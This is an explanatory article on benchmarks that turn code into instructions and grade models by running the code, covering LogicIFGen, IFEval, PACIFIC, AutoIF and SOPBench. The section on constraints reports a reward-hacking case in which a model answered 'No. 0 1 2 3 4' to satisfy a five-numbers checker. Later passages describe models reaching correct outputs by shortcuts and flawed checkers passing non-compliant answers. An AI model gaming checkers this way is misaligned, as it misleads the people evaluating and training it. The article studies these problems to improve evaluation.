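# Instructions generated from code and graded by running the code

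## How instruction following is graded, and what a program adds

Instruction following is the ability of a language model (software that reads text and writes text in reply) to do what a written request asks, in the way it asks. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as satisfying explicit constraints on a response while still performing the task. A tester writes an instruction, such as "summarise this letter in under 300 words and use no commas", gives it to the model, and decides whether the response complies. These decisions are combined into a score over a few hundred instructions. Developers use such scores to compare models and, more recently, to train them.

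The awkward part of grading instruction following is deciding whether a response did what the instruction said. One solution is to start from a computer program. A person or a language model describes in plain language what the program does, and the model under test follows that description on some input. The grader runs the program on the same input and checks whether the two results match, so nobody has to judge the response. It is harder than it seems to say what a match proves about the model.

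### People, judges and programs

People can grade almost any instruction, including ones with no sharp standard, such as "write with a funny tone", an example from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The same paper objects that human grading is slow and expensive, and that a different set of annotators may not reach the same verdicts. How much annotators disagree probably depends on the rules they follow. The annotators for *CompOrca* (2026) used a fixed codebook to label responses as compliant or not, and when a second annotator independently relabelled 150 examples, the labels agreed 96.7% of the time.

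Voting is a looser form of human grading that scales better. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on models' answers, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top four companies within 25 points of each other on the leaderboard's chess-style rating. But a vote records which answer someone preferred, and people may prefer an answer that leaves out half of what was requested.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the instruction and the response and returns a verdict. Evaluators now usually give the judge several small questions instead of one big one. For the *AdvancedIF* benchmark (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a list of up to 20 criteria for each. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. A judge can assess tone and content, which a simple script can't, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge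 Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) still found substantial noise in such verdicts.

A program can also grade responses by applying rules. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *CCR-Bench* that this kind of grading is standardised, scales well and avoids the biases of human or model graders. Rerunning it also takes little compute, and the same response gets the same verdict every time. But it only covers requirements that somebody can write as a rule, so several benchmarks mix methods. Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark uses code to check things like word counts and a judge to check whether a section of a document discusses what it has to.

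### Constraints and procedures

Programs can grade two quite different kinds of instruction, and it is easy to run them together.

A constraint limits the form of a response, such as its length, its format or the words it must contain. A checker is a program that takes the response and returns yes or no, based only on whether the response meets the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question and told to include exactly five numbers in its answer. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checker gave it full credit. Without the constraint, the model had written a proper explanation. LLM judges rated the explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the constrained reply 2.00.

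A procedure gives the model a series of steps to apply to some input, and a program can compute the result. For example, "Sort the list from smallest to largest, remove the repeats, and add up what is left" gives 6 for the list 3, 1, 3, 2. Countless responses satisfy an instruction like "under 300 words", but this procedure has only one right answer for a given list. Producing that answer is the whole task, so filler like "0 1 2 3 4" gets no credit.

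In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction. They note that earlier tests mostly constrained format or content, whereas their own instructions, which a pipeline called LogicIFGen writes from code, are ordered steps that take a model from an initial state to a final one. Xue and colleagues emphasize state. A model can treat a set of constraints as a static checklist, but in a workflow such as booking a flight, it has to remember which step it is on, and what it should do next depends on what has happened so far.

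Grading against a program's output works only where there is a program to run, which leaves out much of what people ask for. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) distinguish procedures that can be executed from those a model can only describe, such as filing taxes or replacing a kitchen faucet. They mined 351,000 of the second kind from web pages. Because such procedures can't be run, they used an LLM judge, which looks for any failure serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal.

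### From a matching output to a followed instruction

Let *f* be a code function, a self-contained piece of program that takes inputs and returns an output, and let *T* be the instruction derived from it, a text description of what *f* does. For a test input *x*, the reference output *f(x)* is what the function returns. The model receives *T* and *x* but not the code, and typically has to work by hand execution, which means following the instruction in text without writing or running a program. The grader gives credit when the model's answer *y* equals *f(x)*. In the list example, *T* is the quoted sentence, *x* is 3, 1, 3, 2, and *f(x)* is 6.

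*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a very plain version of this. Its 55,000 examples contain only arithmetic. The text sets S₁ and S₂ to two given numbers, and every later line computes a new value from two earlier ones by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Procedures range from 5 to 95 steps. A separate program executes the steps and supplies the reference output.

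When *y* equals *f(x)*, the tempting conclusion is that the model followed *T*. When it doesn't, the tempting conclusion is that the model failed to. Both conclusions together need four premises:

1. *T* fixes what *f* does: anyone who follows the text correctly on *x* arrives at *f(x)*.
2. The grader can read the answer off the response and compare it with *f(x)* exactly.
3. A match means that the model followed the steps in *T*.
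4. A mismatch means that it did not.

The list example already poses a problem for premise 1. "Remove the repeats" could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and a total of 6. It could also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1 and 2 and a total of 3. The text permits both readings but the program implements only one, so a model that answers 3 gets no credit even though it followed a reasonable reading.

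Premise 2 is mostly clerical when the answer is a number. Panda and colleagues tell the model to put its final number between two tags, then they extract what is there and round it to three decimal places before comparing. But a model that works out the right number and forgets the tags gets the same score as one that works out nothing.

Premise 3 is where the interesting doubts are. Panda and colleagues print a sample procedure with these five steps:

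- S₃ = S₁ + S₂
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂
- S₅ = S₄ / S₂
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄

The procedure simplifies to S₁² / S₂. Starting from 6 and 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12, and the formula gives 36 / 3, which is also 12. A model that uses this formula therefore gets the right answer for every pair of inputs on which the procedure works, without performing any of the steps as written. Whether that counts as following the instruction depends on whether the tester cares about the result or the steps, and *y* alone can't show which method the model used.

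As for premise 4, a model can carry out 94 steps correctly and make a mistake on the last one. Average accuracy in this benchmark, over 15 models from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The drop alone doesn't show whether the models lost track of the steps, made a division error or stopped early. Panda and colleagues read the generated text and found that missing answers, premature answers and skipped steps were common. Premise 4 also depends on premise 1. If *T* misdescribes *f*, a model that follows *T* faithfully can get *f(x)* wrong as a result.

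The sections that follow test these premises in turn.

### Where the method came from

The practice of writing the program first and the language afterwards predates today's chatbots. In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) wanted to train semantic parsers, which translate ordinary questions into formal queries that a database can execute. New subject areas had no existing questions to train on, so they used a small grammar to generate the formal queries (logical forms), each with a clumsy but faithful English rendering, such as "article that has the largest publication date". Crowd workers then rewrote each rendering as something a person might say, such as "what is the newest published article?" Ten workers rephrased each sentence, each taking 28 seconds on average. The data was cheap largely because workers only had to understand the question, not answer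 it. They produced 12,602 examples in seven subject areas. In the experiments, a parser got credit when its query returned the right answer from the database.

Premise 1 sometimes failed even then. Wang and colleagues checked 20 examples by hand in each area and found that 17% of the rewritten sentences were inaccurate. Workers introduced some of the errors, as when one changed a three-star restaurant to a three-star hotel. Others came from the generated English, such as "player that has the least number of team", which was rewritten as "player with the lowest jersey number". In both cases the query still ran and returned an answer, but it answered a different question from the rewritten one.

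*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to questions about pictures. A computer placed and rendered the cubes, spheres and cylinders in each picture, so there is a complete record of every scene. Each question starts as a small program that runs on that record. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects and counts them. Running the program gives the answer, and a text template gives the question's wording. Ninety families of such programs, with an average of four templates each, yielded nearly a million questions about 100,000 pictures.

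Much of the work in CLEVR went into keeping the text of each question consistent with its program. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are there, so the generator searches for wordings that fit the scene and discards the rest. Words like "behind" were harder because their ordinary meaning depends on viewpoint and context. Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically, based on the camera's direction. This makes the program unambiguous, but a reader of the question never sees the definition.

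The other worry was that a model might give the right answer for the wrong reason. CLEVR's name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching. To keep models from relying on similar cues, Johnson and colleagues balanced how often each answer appeared within each family of questions. This seems to have worked, at least against crude guessing. A baseline model given the question but not the picture scored about 12.5% when asked for a colour, which is chance with eight colours.

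IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, made checking by program a standard way to test how well chat models follow instructions. Its instructions are constraints rather than procedures, and they come in 25 types, including a minimum number of words, a fixed number of bullet points, a required closing phrase, no commas and all capital letters. To make the 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then to vary the phrasing, and reviewed the results by hand.

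A program can fail a response that follows the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model does so but puts the sentence in bold. A plain text comparison fails the response because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. IFEval therefore reports two scores. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it also checks versions without the formatting marks, without the first line and without the last line, in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. This corrects some wrong failures but also passes some bad responses, since removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit. The difference was small for GPT-4, which satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

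Neither benchmark stayed hard for long. According to *DDRprog* (2018), new architectures soon solved CLEVR, with and without access to the programs behind the questions. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on them. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%.

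IFBench still tests constraints. To grade procedures, researchers returned to the 2015 method of writing the program first and deriving the text from it. A language model now does the writing, which Wang and colleagues had split between a grammar and crowd workers.

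## Turning a code function into an instruction, step by step

LogicIFGen, which Zhang and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised in January 2026, starts with a working program, called the seed function, and a few inputs to try it on. It produces an instruction in conversational English and the correct answer for each input. A language model does all the rewriting.

The paper's running example is a Python function called `max_drinkable_potions`. It takes a list of numbers, each the effect of one potion on a player's health, and some potions are harmful. The function sorts the potions from best to worst and adds their effects to a running total one at a time. Each potion also goes into a heap, a structure from which a program can always take the smallest item. If the total drops below zero, the function removes the worst potion from the heap. At the end, it returns the number of potions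 left in the heap.

### Removing the names

The first step hides the program's purpose without changing what the program does. The language model renames the function to `f`, the list of potions to `A`, the player's health to `val` and the heap to `h`, and it deletes any comments. Zhang and colleagues want to keep a model from relying on knowledge of the subject instead of following the steps. From the original names, a model could infer that the goal is to drink as many potions as possible without dying. It could then take the good potions first, stop in time and report the right number without using a heap.

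Models do seem to rely on names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave models a program and an input and asked what the program would return, first with the original names and then without them. The share of correct first attempts fell from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, and from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, whose programs are closer to everyday software. Renaming doesn't change what these programs return, so a model that only traced the code should have scored about the same both times. Le and colleagues think names act as cues for code the models have memorised.

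By contrast, Gu had earlier reported no significant drop on *CRUXEval*, a 2024 benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions, after replacing the variable names with `x0`, `x1` and so on. The function on Gu's slide was already named `f` and had variables like `s` and `m`, so perhaps the original names revealed little about what it did. That can't be the whole explanation, because variable names in LiveCodeBench are typically only about two characters long.

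Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also tested misleading names in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They consistently replaced the names in a program with names from an unrelated one, which left the program's behaviour unchanged. On tasks such as summarising and completing code, models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading, and their answers often shifted toward what the borrowed names suggested. The large models in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, but the result agrees with Le and colleagues' finding.

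The models in all of these tests read code, whereas a model tested with LogicIFGen reads only a description of the code, so names could have a larger or smaller effect there. Renaming may also hide very little when the algorithm is familiar. Le and colleagues found that models could still summarise LiveCodeBench programs without the original names. GPT-4o's summaries scored 70.1 out of 100, down from 73.4, and models correctly described a program that turns a string into a palindrome with either set of names. LogicIFGen also uses competition code, so renaming probably stops a model from getting the answer from a name but doesn't stop it from recognising a familiar exercise.

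### Adding state trackers

In the same request, the language model adds one to three state trackers, which are counters or maximums that record how the function ran. Zhang and colleagues let the model choose how many: one for a function with a single main operation, two for one with two distinct parts, and three for one with several phases. Each tracker must measure something different that affects the result, so it can't count simple assignments. The function then returns its original output and the tracker values.

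The potion function has two trackers. `rm` counts the numbers removed from the heap, and `max_sz` records the most items the heap ever held. A model that guesses the output or reaches it by a shortcut will probably not get both trackers right too.

`rm` is a weak choice, though. Every number goes into the heap and either stays there or comes out, so the count of removals is always the length of the list minus the output. A model that has the output can therefore calculate `rm` without tracking removals. The prompt has a rule against trackers that duplicate each other, but none against a tracker that duplicates the output.

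Trackers can also reintroduce some of the hints. In an instruction derived from a problem on POJ, a site that hosts programming exercises, the trackers are named `find_calls` and `unions`, although the language model had replaced the other names with letters like `A`, `B` and `g`. Readers who have taken an algorithms course are likely to recognise union-find from the tracker names. It is a standard method for recording which items belong to the same group.

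### Making the function more complicated

Next, the language model rewrites the function so that its logic is harder but its inputs and main result stay the same. Zhang and colleagues give the model eight strategies, such as splitting the work into stages, storing partial results for reuse, or repeatedly dividing the problem in half. The trackers may change to suit the new logic. LogicIFGen can repeat this step, but they ran it only once per function for their benchmark.

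The potion function seems to have skipped this step, since the printed version differs from the original only in its names and trackers. Another function in the benchmark illustrates the step better. Part of it finds the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. A single pass along the list would be enough, but the function repeatedly splits the list in half until each piece is a single number, then combines the results. For a list of four numbers, the halving routine runs seven times and goes three levels deep. Zhang and colleagues don't print the original program, but their prompt encourages this sort of rewriting.

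Because the main result stays the same, a model can solve the simple underlying problem and skip the added steps, as it could with Panda and colleagues' arithmetic. Only the trackers depend on the extra work. In the halving example, the trackers are the number of times the routine runs and how deep it goes, and a single pass along the list produces neither. A model could still calculate the number of runs without halving the list, because it is always one less than twice the list's length.

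Grading still works if the rewriting accidentally changes the function's output, because the reference output comes from the rewritten function, which is also the one the instruction describes. The program no longer has to solve the competition problem it came from.

### Describing the code as if by telephone

The language model then turns the finished code into text. Zhang and colleagues ask it to imagine giving directions over the phone to someone who will do the work by hand and can't see the code. The directions must cover every loop, condition and counter, including where each index begins and ends. They must not mention the name of the problem or what the calculation is for. The prompt also supplies phrases like "What you're going to do is..." so that the text sounds like speech. The resulting text has three parts, covering the inputs, the steps and the outputs.

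Zhang and colleagues chose ordinary language because people mostly use it to give AI agents instructions, including complicated ones with conditions and exceptions. Giving a model the code itself would have tested how well it reads code.

For the potion function, the description turns the heap into a bag from which you can always pull the smallest number. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Sort `A` from largest to smallest and call the new list `B`. Start with an empty bag `h`, and set `val`, `rm` and `max_sz` to 0.
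2. Take the next number from `B`, add it to `val`, and drop it into the bag.
3. Count what is in the bag. If the count is higher than `max_sz`, make it the new `max_sz`.
4. If `val` is now below zero, take the smallest number out of the bag, subtract it from `val`, and add 1 to `rm`.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until `B` runs out. Report how many numbers are in the bag, then `rm` and `max_sz`.

Other descriptions vary in how much they explain. One uses exclusive-or, an operation on two binary numbers, and explains it as writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match. Another leaves in the condition `arr[L[-1]] < arr[i]`, which would confuse a reader who doesn't know that Python uses −1 to mean the last item in a list. A language model trained on a lot of Python is unlikely to have trouble with this, but the condition makes the task a little closer to reading code.

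### Working through one input

Suppose *n* is 4 and `A` is 4, −5, 2, −3. Sorting gives 4, 2, −3, −5, and the numbers then go into the bag in that order. The table shows the values just after each number goes in.

| Number added | `val` | Items in bag | `max_sz` | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Nothing comes out |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Nothing comes out |
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Nothing comes out |
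| −5 | −2 | 4 | 4 | −5 comes out, leaving `val` at 3 and three items |

The correct answer is therefore an output of 3, with `rm` = 1 and `max_sz` = 4.

Now suppose a model sees that −5 will push the total below zero and removes it before counting the bag, so it never counts more than three items. Its output is still 3 and its `rm` is still 1, but it reports `max_sz` = 3 and fails, because the instruction says to count first and remove afterwards. Of the three numbers, only `max_sz` is affected by the order. Removing −5 first would be a sensible way to solve the potion problem, which is about how many potions are left.

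It does so only because this input requires a removal. If `A` is 4, 2, 1, −3, the total never drops below zero, so counting first and removing first give the same answers: an output of 4, no removals and a maximum of 4. A tracker can reveal a departure from the steps only on inputs where the departure changes the tracker's value, so it is worth trying each instruction on several inputs.

### Reviewing the text and running the code

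Before anyone uses the instruction, a language model reviews it alongside the code and judges whether a person could follow the text without seeing the code and get exactly the same output and tracker values. The model returns a yes or no, its reasoning, a list of anything missing, and an estimate of the percentage of the code's operations that the text covers. Typical omissions would be a counter update, the condition that ends a loop, or what to do with an empty list.

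If the verdict is no, the instruction is revised to address the listed omissions and reviewed again. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three rounds and discarded instructions that still failed. Human experts later audited the results. Seeing the code should make it easier to notice a missing step, but it might also make vague wording seem clearer than it is, because a reviewer who knows what the program does can unknowingly fill in the intended meaning.

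LogicIFGen produces the reference outputs without a language model, by running the finished function on each test input and recording the output and tracker values. It first discards any inputs that make the function crash, which can happen because of the changes that made the function more complicated. In the paper's example, a potion list contains the word "hey", and the program stops with an error because Python can't sort a word among numbers.

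The model under test then receives the instruction and one input, and has to work out both the output and the trackers by hand.

### Scoring difficulty

It is hard to say how difficult a passage of English is to follow. Here every passage has a program behind it, so Zhang and colleagues measure the program instead:

Score = 3*D* + 2*F* + *C* + 0.5*L*

The four measures are:

- *D*, nesting depth, is the largest number of loops, conditions or similar structures that sit one inside another.
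- *F* is the number of function calls in the code. Built-in functions count too, such as `len`, which gives the length of a list.
- *C*, cyclomatic complexity, reflects how many places there are where the program can go more than one way.
- *L* is the number of lines in the function.

Cyclomatic complexity comes from McCabe (1976), who wanted to identify programs that would be hard to test or maintain. It is calculated from a graph of the program, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an arrow for each possible move from one block to another. For a single function, the complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes, plus 2. The potion function with its trackers has 9 arrows and 7 nodes, so its complexity is 4. McCabe also proved that the complexity equals the number of decision points plus 1. The potion function has one loop and two conditions, which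 again makes 4.

Zhang and colleagues describe *C* both as the number of decision points and as the number of independent paths, which would differ by 1. Their published totals show that they add 1 to the number of decision points. The 426 functions in the benchmark contain 2,049 loops and 2,253 conditional statements, an average of 10.10 per function, and the paper gives an average complexity of 11.10.

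The conditions in the potion function sit inside its loop, so *D* is 2. The code calls other functions in six places and is 17 lines long. Its score is:

3 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 4 + 0.5 × 17 = 30.5

Without the trackers, the original has four calls, a complexity of 3 and 12 lines, and scores 23. The trackers raise the score by about a third, which seems fair because whoever follows the instruction has to keep track of them.

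Zhang and colleagues call the weights intuitive and offer little other support for them. As evidence that this kind of weighting works, they cite *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), which tested a different measure. That measure, Cognitive Complexity, was introduced by the software company SonarSource in 2017. It adds points for loops, conditions and other breaks in a program's flow, with extra points when they are nested. The loop in the potion function would earn 1 point and each of the two conditions 2, for a total of 5. Cognitive Complexity gives no points for line count or ordinary function calls, which supply 20.5 of the 30.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

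The evidence for Cognitive Complexity is partial. Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined data from 10 studies, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder. The results were mixed on whether they also gave fewer correct answers about it, which is the outcome closest to what LogicIFGen tests.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an older, more relevant experiment by Kasto and colleagues. It studied exam answers in which first-year programming students worked out by hand what a program would output. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth both correlated significantly with the students' results, which gives some support for including *C* and *D*. Two dynamic measures, which reflect what happens when the program runs, also correlated significantly.

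Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't account for what happens when the code runs. The potion function scores 30.5 whether the list has 4 numbers or 40, though the longer list takes roughly ten times as many steps to process by hand. Nesting depth has the largest weight, but function calls add more to the average score, about 25 points compared with 9.5, because the average function in the benchmark has about 12.4 calls and a nesting depth of 3.16. Including length in the formula is also questionable. McCabe argued against judging programs by their size, because a 50-line program made up of 25 conditions in a row can have 33.5 million different paths.

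Still, the score roughly ranks the instructions by difficulty. All 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on the highest-scoring third of the instructions than on the lowest-scoring third. This is weak evidence for the particular weights, because difficult functions are probably longer, deeper and more branched all at once, so many other sets of weights would give a similar ranking.

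### Building LogicIFEval

Zhang and colleagues found that simple seed functions don't produce challenging instructions, even after the step that complicates them. So for their benchmark, LogicIFEval, they started from solutions to hard simulation problems, in which the program carries out a long process step by step. The problems came from POJ and from Codeforces, a site that runs programming competitions. On Codeforces, they chose problems with the tag "implementation" and a difficulty rating above 1700. For POJ, they used lists of difficult simulation problems from users online. The resulting code is fairly complex by McCabe's standard. Its average cyclomatic complexity is 11.10, and McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10, which he called reasonable but "not magical".

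They collected 1,107 functions and first removed near-duplicates. They used an OpenAI model to convert each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were. When two functions had a similarity above 0.7 (the maximum is 1), they kept only the longer one, reasoning that longer code tends to contain richer logic.

Next they removed test inputs that would be unreasonable to work through by hand, or whose results were badly formatted. A test case had to go if:

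- any state tracker reached 50 or more
- the output had more than six decimal places
- an input number was larger than 10 million in size
- the tracker values came back in the wrong format

The purpose was to ensure that failures reflected poor instruction following rather than laborious calculation. The limit on trackers helps because a tracker often counts how many times a loop runs, but a loop without a tracker could still run hundreds of times.

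Finally, they dropped any function with fewer than three remaining test inputs. This left 426 functions and 3,050 test inputs, or about seven per function. The paper gives 426 as both the number of functions that remained after filtering and the number of finished instructions. Either every instruction passed its review within three rounds, or Zhang and colleagues counted the functions only after the reviews.

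OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the instructions and was also one of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues later tested on them. The instructions average 662 words, and the team used the difficulty scores to divide them into 142 easy, 145 medium and 139 hard ones. For researchers with less computing power, the team also selected a smaller set of 102 from across the range of scores, and the models ranked in almost the same order on it.

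A model passes an instruction only if it gives the correct output and tracker values for every test input. If a model gets 95% of inputs right and its errors are independent, it would pass about 70% of instructions with seven test inputs each.

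## Other tasks derived from programs

LogicIFGen's instructions all call for a few values that a function would return. Researchers have also used programs to grade prose, actions in a company's computer system, and new code. The kind of response limits how a program can help with grading, because a program can compute a value beforehand but can only check whether prose meets the requirements.

### Values

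*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) builds procedures from small operations instead of describing long programs. Each of its 22 operations takes a number or a string (a piece of text) and returns a number or a string. For instance, one finds the next prime number, and another moves every letter back one place in the alphabet. Every operation has an English version and matching code in Python, Java and C++, so no language model is needed to describe the program, whereas LogicIFGen used o4-mini for this.

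A generator chains the operations so that each one works on the result of the one before. A chain that starts with the number 4 could go like this:

1. Find the first perfect square after the number. This gives 9.
2. Find the next prime number. This gives 11.
3. Write it in Roman numerals. This gives XI.
4. Write the string three times in a row. This gives XIXIXI.
5. Add up the letters' positions in the alphabet. This gives 99.

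The generator chooses operations at random, but each operation must accept the type of value the previous one produced. After step 3 the chain holds a string, so the next operation must accept a string. The output also has to stay close to a target length, which the tester sets in characters for strings and in bits for numbers. Some operations lengthen the output and others shorten it, so the generator tracks the expected length and chooses the next operation accordingly. Without this control, the output could easily grow far too long, since five triplings in a row would make a string 243 times as long.

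All the random choices depend on a seed, a number that fixes where a random number generator starts. The same seed always gives the same benchmark, and a new seed gives new inputs and new chains of about the same difficulty. This is meant to protect against contamination, which happens when the test questions are already in a model's training data. A new seed makes memorised answers useless, but every version uses the same pool of operations, so a model trained on old versions would still have had a lot of practice with them. Dreyfuss and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested this protection.

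The model has to report the result of every operation, each between its own numbered tags. This blocks more shortcuts than LogicIFGen's trackers do, since a model can't go directly from 4 to 99. It can still produce each result by any method, such as recalling memorized perfect squares.

Dreyfuss and colleagues calculate two scores from these results. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of chains in which every result is correct. Instruction-level accuracy is the fraction of correct results in each chain, averaged over all chains.

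Instruction-level accuracy is probably lower than the share of operations a model performs correctly, because one mistake can make later results wrong too. Suppose a model answers 4 in step 1, because 4 is already a perfect square, and then performs the other four operations correctly. Its remaining results are 5, V, VVV and 66. All five results differ from the expected ones, so the model scores zero for the chain. If its only mistake had been in step 5, it would have scored 80%.

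Dreyfuss and colleagues generated 15 benchmarks of 99 samples each, using chains of 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 operations and target lengths of 3, 5 or 10. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer and as the target length increased. On the hardest benchmark, almost every model had a prompt-level accuracy of 0%, and the best reached 28%.

These scores are very low for operations that Dreyfuss and colleagues designed to be easy for a first-year computer science student. They conclude that combining operations is a serious bottleneck for models. They cite Claude Sonnet 4, which scored over 65% at the instruction level on both simple and complex operations, but 0% on the hardest benchmark. The way errors accumulate over a chain of operations could explain most of this gap. A model that gets each operation right 65% of the time, independently, will complete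 a chain of 15 about 0.2% of the time, so it would probably complete none in 99 attempts. To complete 28% of such chains, it would need to get about 92% of operations right.

A bigger problem with using these results as evidence about derived instructions is that in all the reported runs, the models received the operations only as code, never in English. The scores therefore measure how well models trace code by hand, much as CRUXEval does, rather than how well they follow English instructions. Scores on the English versions could be quite different, partly because the wording of some operations has gaps that the code doesn't have.

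The prompt may have held some models back too. It tells the model to execute the instructions step by step, but also "Do NOT output any extra information". A model can do both only if it reasons before it starts its reply rather than in the reply itself. Dreyfuss and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B usually kept to the required format but gave wrong answers, mainly because it didn't write out its reasoning. It may have left the reasoning out because the prompt forbade extra information. Most of gpt-oss-120b's errors, by contrast, came from breaking the format, but it still ranked first.

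The ranking looks quite unlike the one for general instruction following on the Arena leaderboard:

| Model | PACIFIC | Instruction following | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Dreyfuss and colleagues think the difference suggests that PACIFIC measures a distinct ability. That seems likely, because tracing code has little in common with winning votes on Arena. But six models are very few for comparing rankings, and Qwen3-235B's fourth place may be partly due to the prompt.

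### Free text

IFEval's checkers cover only 25 types of constraint, such as word limits. To get many more, Dong, Lu and colleagues had a language model write both the constraints and the checkers (*Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, 2024). They developed the method, called AutoIF, at Alibaba to produce training data.

In AutoIF the instruction comes first and the program second, the reverse of LogicIFGen. The risk is much the same, because the checker may not test what the instruction requests. Dong and colleagues try to catch such mismatches before they use an instruction:

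1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and a language model writes variations on them.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several checkers. It also writes test cases, which are sample responses with a label for whether the response follows the instruction.
3. Every checker runs on every test case. A test case survives if more than half of the checkers agree with its label, and a checker survives if it gets more than half of the test cases right. An instruction needs at least one surviving checker and one surviving test case.
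4. The model translates each surviving checker back into an instruction. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, compares the translation with the original. If the two contradict each other, AutoIF discards the instruction.

The last step removes about 15% of what reaches it. It is needed because the same model writes the checkers and the test cases. If the model misunderstands an instruction, it can easily make the same mistake in both, and they will agree.

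Some mismatches between instruction and checker still get through. Dong and colleagues print a few examples of finished data, including an instruction to write a five-line verse with a strict AABBA rhyme. Lines 1, 2 and 5 should rhyme, and so should lines 3 and 4. The checker looks only at the last character of each line. It also tests the wrong pattern, requiring lines 1, 2 and 3 to end in the same character and lines 4 and 5 to share a different one.

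The verse that passed is about decision trees, and its lines end with "bright,", "might,", "false,", "horse." and "course." The rhyme scheme is AABCC, so the verse doesn't follow the instruction. It passes because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops. A proper limerick would fail unless its punctuation happened to fit. The responses in these examples passed more than 80% of their checkers, so if this instruction had other checkers, the verse passed most of them too.

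Another printed checker is meant to enforce "under twenty words" but accepts exactly twenty. Step 4 could easily miss this much smaller mistake, because a translation that says "at most twenty words" hardly contradicts the original. AutoIF discards only contradictions, so a vague translation such as "write five lines that rhyme" could also pass.

Dong and colleagues tested the filters by leaving them out and training a small model, Qwen2-7B, on the resulting data. With all the filters, the model satisfied every constraint in 46.6% of IFEval's prompts on the loose score. Leaving out the back-translation lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, leaving out the comparison between checkers and test cases lowered it by 1.6, and leaving out all the filters lowered it by 2.2. So the filters helped a little, at least on IFEval. They may matter more for constraints like rhyme, which are harder to write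 a checker for than a word limit.

The checkers also don't test whether a response is useful. To make full prompts, Dong and colleagues attach each instruction to real questions that people have asked chatbots, and some combinations are absurd, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words. AutoIF therefore relies on a language model to rate how well each response answers the question, and keeps only those that score at least 8 out of 10. A reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be rejected at this step. The share of samples that passed was 28% when Qwen2-72B did all the writing and rating, and 34% when GPT-4 did.

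Alibaba went on to use AutoIF for Qwen2-Instruct, a family of models that it released publicly.

### Actions

Many language models now work as agents, which means they can call tools, such as functions that look up a bank account or transfer money. A company that uses an agent for customer service will want it to follow the company's rules as well as satisfy the customer. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow such rules by stating them in both prose and code. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, and an earlier version of the work was titled *AgentOrca* (2025).

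The agent reads the rules in prose. Under one rule, it must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test before it schedules a driving test. Some rules offer a choice, such as proving identity with either a password or a social security number. Others set an order, so before renewing a vehicle's insurance, the agent must verify first that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is currently insured. Each verification requires a tool call, and some have requirements of their own.

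The code version of the rules acts as an oracle, meaning that the grader treats its answers as correct. It uses the same tools and starting database as the agent. Whenever the agent attempts an action the rules govern, the code checks whether the conditions hold.

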